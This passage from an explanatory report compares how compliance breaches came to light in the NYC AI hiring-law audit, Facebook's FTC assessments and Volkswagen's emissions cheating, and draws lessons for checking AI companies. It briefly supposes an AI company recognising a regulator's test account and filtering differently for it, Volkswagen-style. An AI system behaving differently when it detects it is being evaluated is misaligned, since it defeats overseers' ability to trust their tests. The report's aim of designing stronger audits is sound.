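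If all 17 are real violations, the city found one of 18, or about 6%. The true share may be higher, since the auditors called these cases potential violations and some might have an innocent explanation. For example, an employer without a published bias audit may not use any software that the law covers. The share could also be lower, because neither review could easily find an employer that used a tool and didn't disclose it. The auditors reported that the city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing.

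The Comptroller's report of December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints are another important source of evidence, but rejected applicants who don't know that software screened their applications have no reason to complain. The audit made 13 recommendations to the city. It had consequences for the regulator, but the 17 potential cases did not automatically lead to penalties for the employers.

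This is the only case here in which two examiners checked the same sample, so it is possible to separate the examiners' skill from the companies' behaviour. An official who read only the city's review would have thought that about 3% of the companies had a problem.

### Facebook's outside assessor

The FTC finalised an order against Facebook in August 2012, having accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order forbade Facebook to mislead users about their privacy and required it to run a privacy programme. An independent assessor had to examine that programme every two years for 20 years.

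The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. In December 2015, *The Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data from Facebook profiles. Facebook asked the people who held the data to delete it and accepted their written assurances that they had.

Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy, told reporters in March 2018 how it had obtained the data, and newspapers reported that copies still existed. The FTC opened an investigation that month. In July 2019 it alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order in several ways, for example by letting apps collect data about users' friends while its privacy settings suggested that users could prevent this. One alleged breach began in December 2012, four months after the order became final. Facebook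 agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

An outside assessor, PwC, had examined Facebook repeatedly while, according to the FTC, the company was breaking the order. PwC may have correctly answered the question it was assessing, since a programme's controls can work as its managers describe them and still let through data that a user asked the company to withhold. Under the new settlement, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC must also approve the assessor.

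### Volkswagen's tests in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. In these laboratory tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Software in the cars detected the sequence and turned the pollution controls up. On ordinary roads the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

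Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that the readings had technical causes and offered a recall, but California officials retested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published.

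The official test accurately measured what the car did in the laboratory, but it failed because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like. An AI company that recognised a regulator's account could likewise treat it differently, for instance by applying strict filters only to that account. Testers would be more likely to notice this if they also used ordinary customers' accounts, which the company would have no reason to single out.

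### How each problem came to light

The table sets the cases side by side. It lists Waymo twice because the summer repair and the November bar had different results.

| Case | What the order or law required | What revealed the problem | Who found it | Delay | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A complete crash report | The car's own video | Regulators | 22 days to the suspension | Lost permits and about $2.1 million |
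| Waymo, summer repair | Keeping cars out of closed freeway lanes | New incidents on the road | Authorities, the public and Waymo | About 14 weeks to the next listed incident | Freeway bar and a second recall |
| Waymo, November bar | No driverless cars on California freeways | No breach reported | – | – | – |
| Clearview AI | Ending unlawful collection, deleting data and proving it | No proof by the deadline | The French regulator | About 4 months to the decision | €5.2 million, unpaid in May 2023 |
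| New York employers | Published bias audits and notices to candidates | A second review of the same companies | State auditors | Up to 29 months | Recommendations to the city |
| Facebook | Honest privacy promises and a working programme | A whistleblower and news reports | Journalists, then the FTC | More than 5 years | $5 billion and stricter assessments |
| Volkswagen | Emissions below the legal limit | Measurements on the road | University researchers | About 5 years to publication | More than $30 billion in total costs |

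A company's statement that it had complied did not settle the matter in any of these cases. Clearview made no such statement. Waymo truthfully reported that it had installed its update, but this did not show whether the update worked. Even for the November bar, which has no reported breaches, the evidence is mainly what people have seen on the road, and no one has published a full check of the cars' movements.

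The companies' records were more useful than their conclusions. Cruise's video contradicted its report, and Waymo's recall notices are the source for most of the known incidents. This is a practical reason to demand original logs and footage from an AI company along with its summary of them, so that an examiner can check the summary against the originals.

Independent data mattered most for Facebook and Volkswagen, where official checks had given reassuring results. Those breaches also took the longest to discover. Facebook's users couldn't see which developers received their data, and drivers couldn't tell by smell whether nitrogen oxide levels were illegal. Police officers and other drivers could see Waymo's errors. The time it took to discover a breach seems to depend less on how often officials checked than on whether someone outside the company could observe it.

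If that pattern holds for AI models, outsiders should find a failure in a public chatbot fairly quickly, as reporters did when they repeated their tests of Grok. A forbidden model that only a company's engineers can use is closer to the Facebook case, and regulators might learn about it years later from a former employee. Seven rows are too few to establish the pattern, especially since the cases come from different industries and the delays don't all measure the same thing.

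### Breaches that nobody found

These cases also give a distorted picture of how often companies disobey orders. A breach enters the public record only if someone discovers it, and companies that obey rarely attract reporters or investigators.

Suppose, as an invented example, that regulators issue 100 orders and companies break 20 of them. Ten of the breaches happen in public, where each has a 90% chance of being discovered, and ten happen inside companies, where the chance is 20%.

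| | Broken orders | Breaches discovered | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Inside the company | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 9 |

Someone who counted only the discovered breaches would conclude that companies broke 11% of the orders, when the true figure was 20%. Someone who only read about those breaches might think companies nearly always disobey. Both would also think hidden breaches were rare, because only 2 of the 11 discovered breaches had been hidden, although half of all breaches were.

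For the same reason, the table probably understates the average delay across all breaches. A breach that has gone unnoticed for eight years, for example, is not in the table.

Some orders, including the June 2026 order against Anthropic and the FTC's model-deletion orders, are not covered here because nobody has published an independent check of them. Their absence from the list of failures is not evidence that the companies complied.

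The New York audit comes closest to avoiding the problem, because the auditors rechecked companies that the city had mostly cleared. Other regulators could do this deliberately by choosing closed cases at random and giving them to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's conclusions. If the second team rechecked 50 cases from a large pool and found no missed breaches, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the closed cases contained one. That figure would cover only breaches the second team could recognise. If both teams relied on the same company logs, they could both miss whatever the companies had left out.
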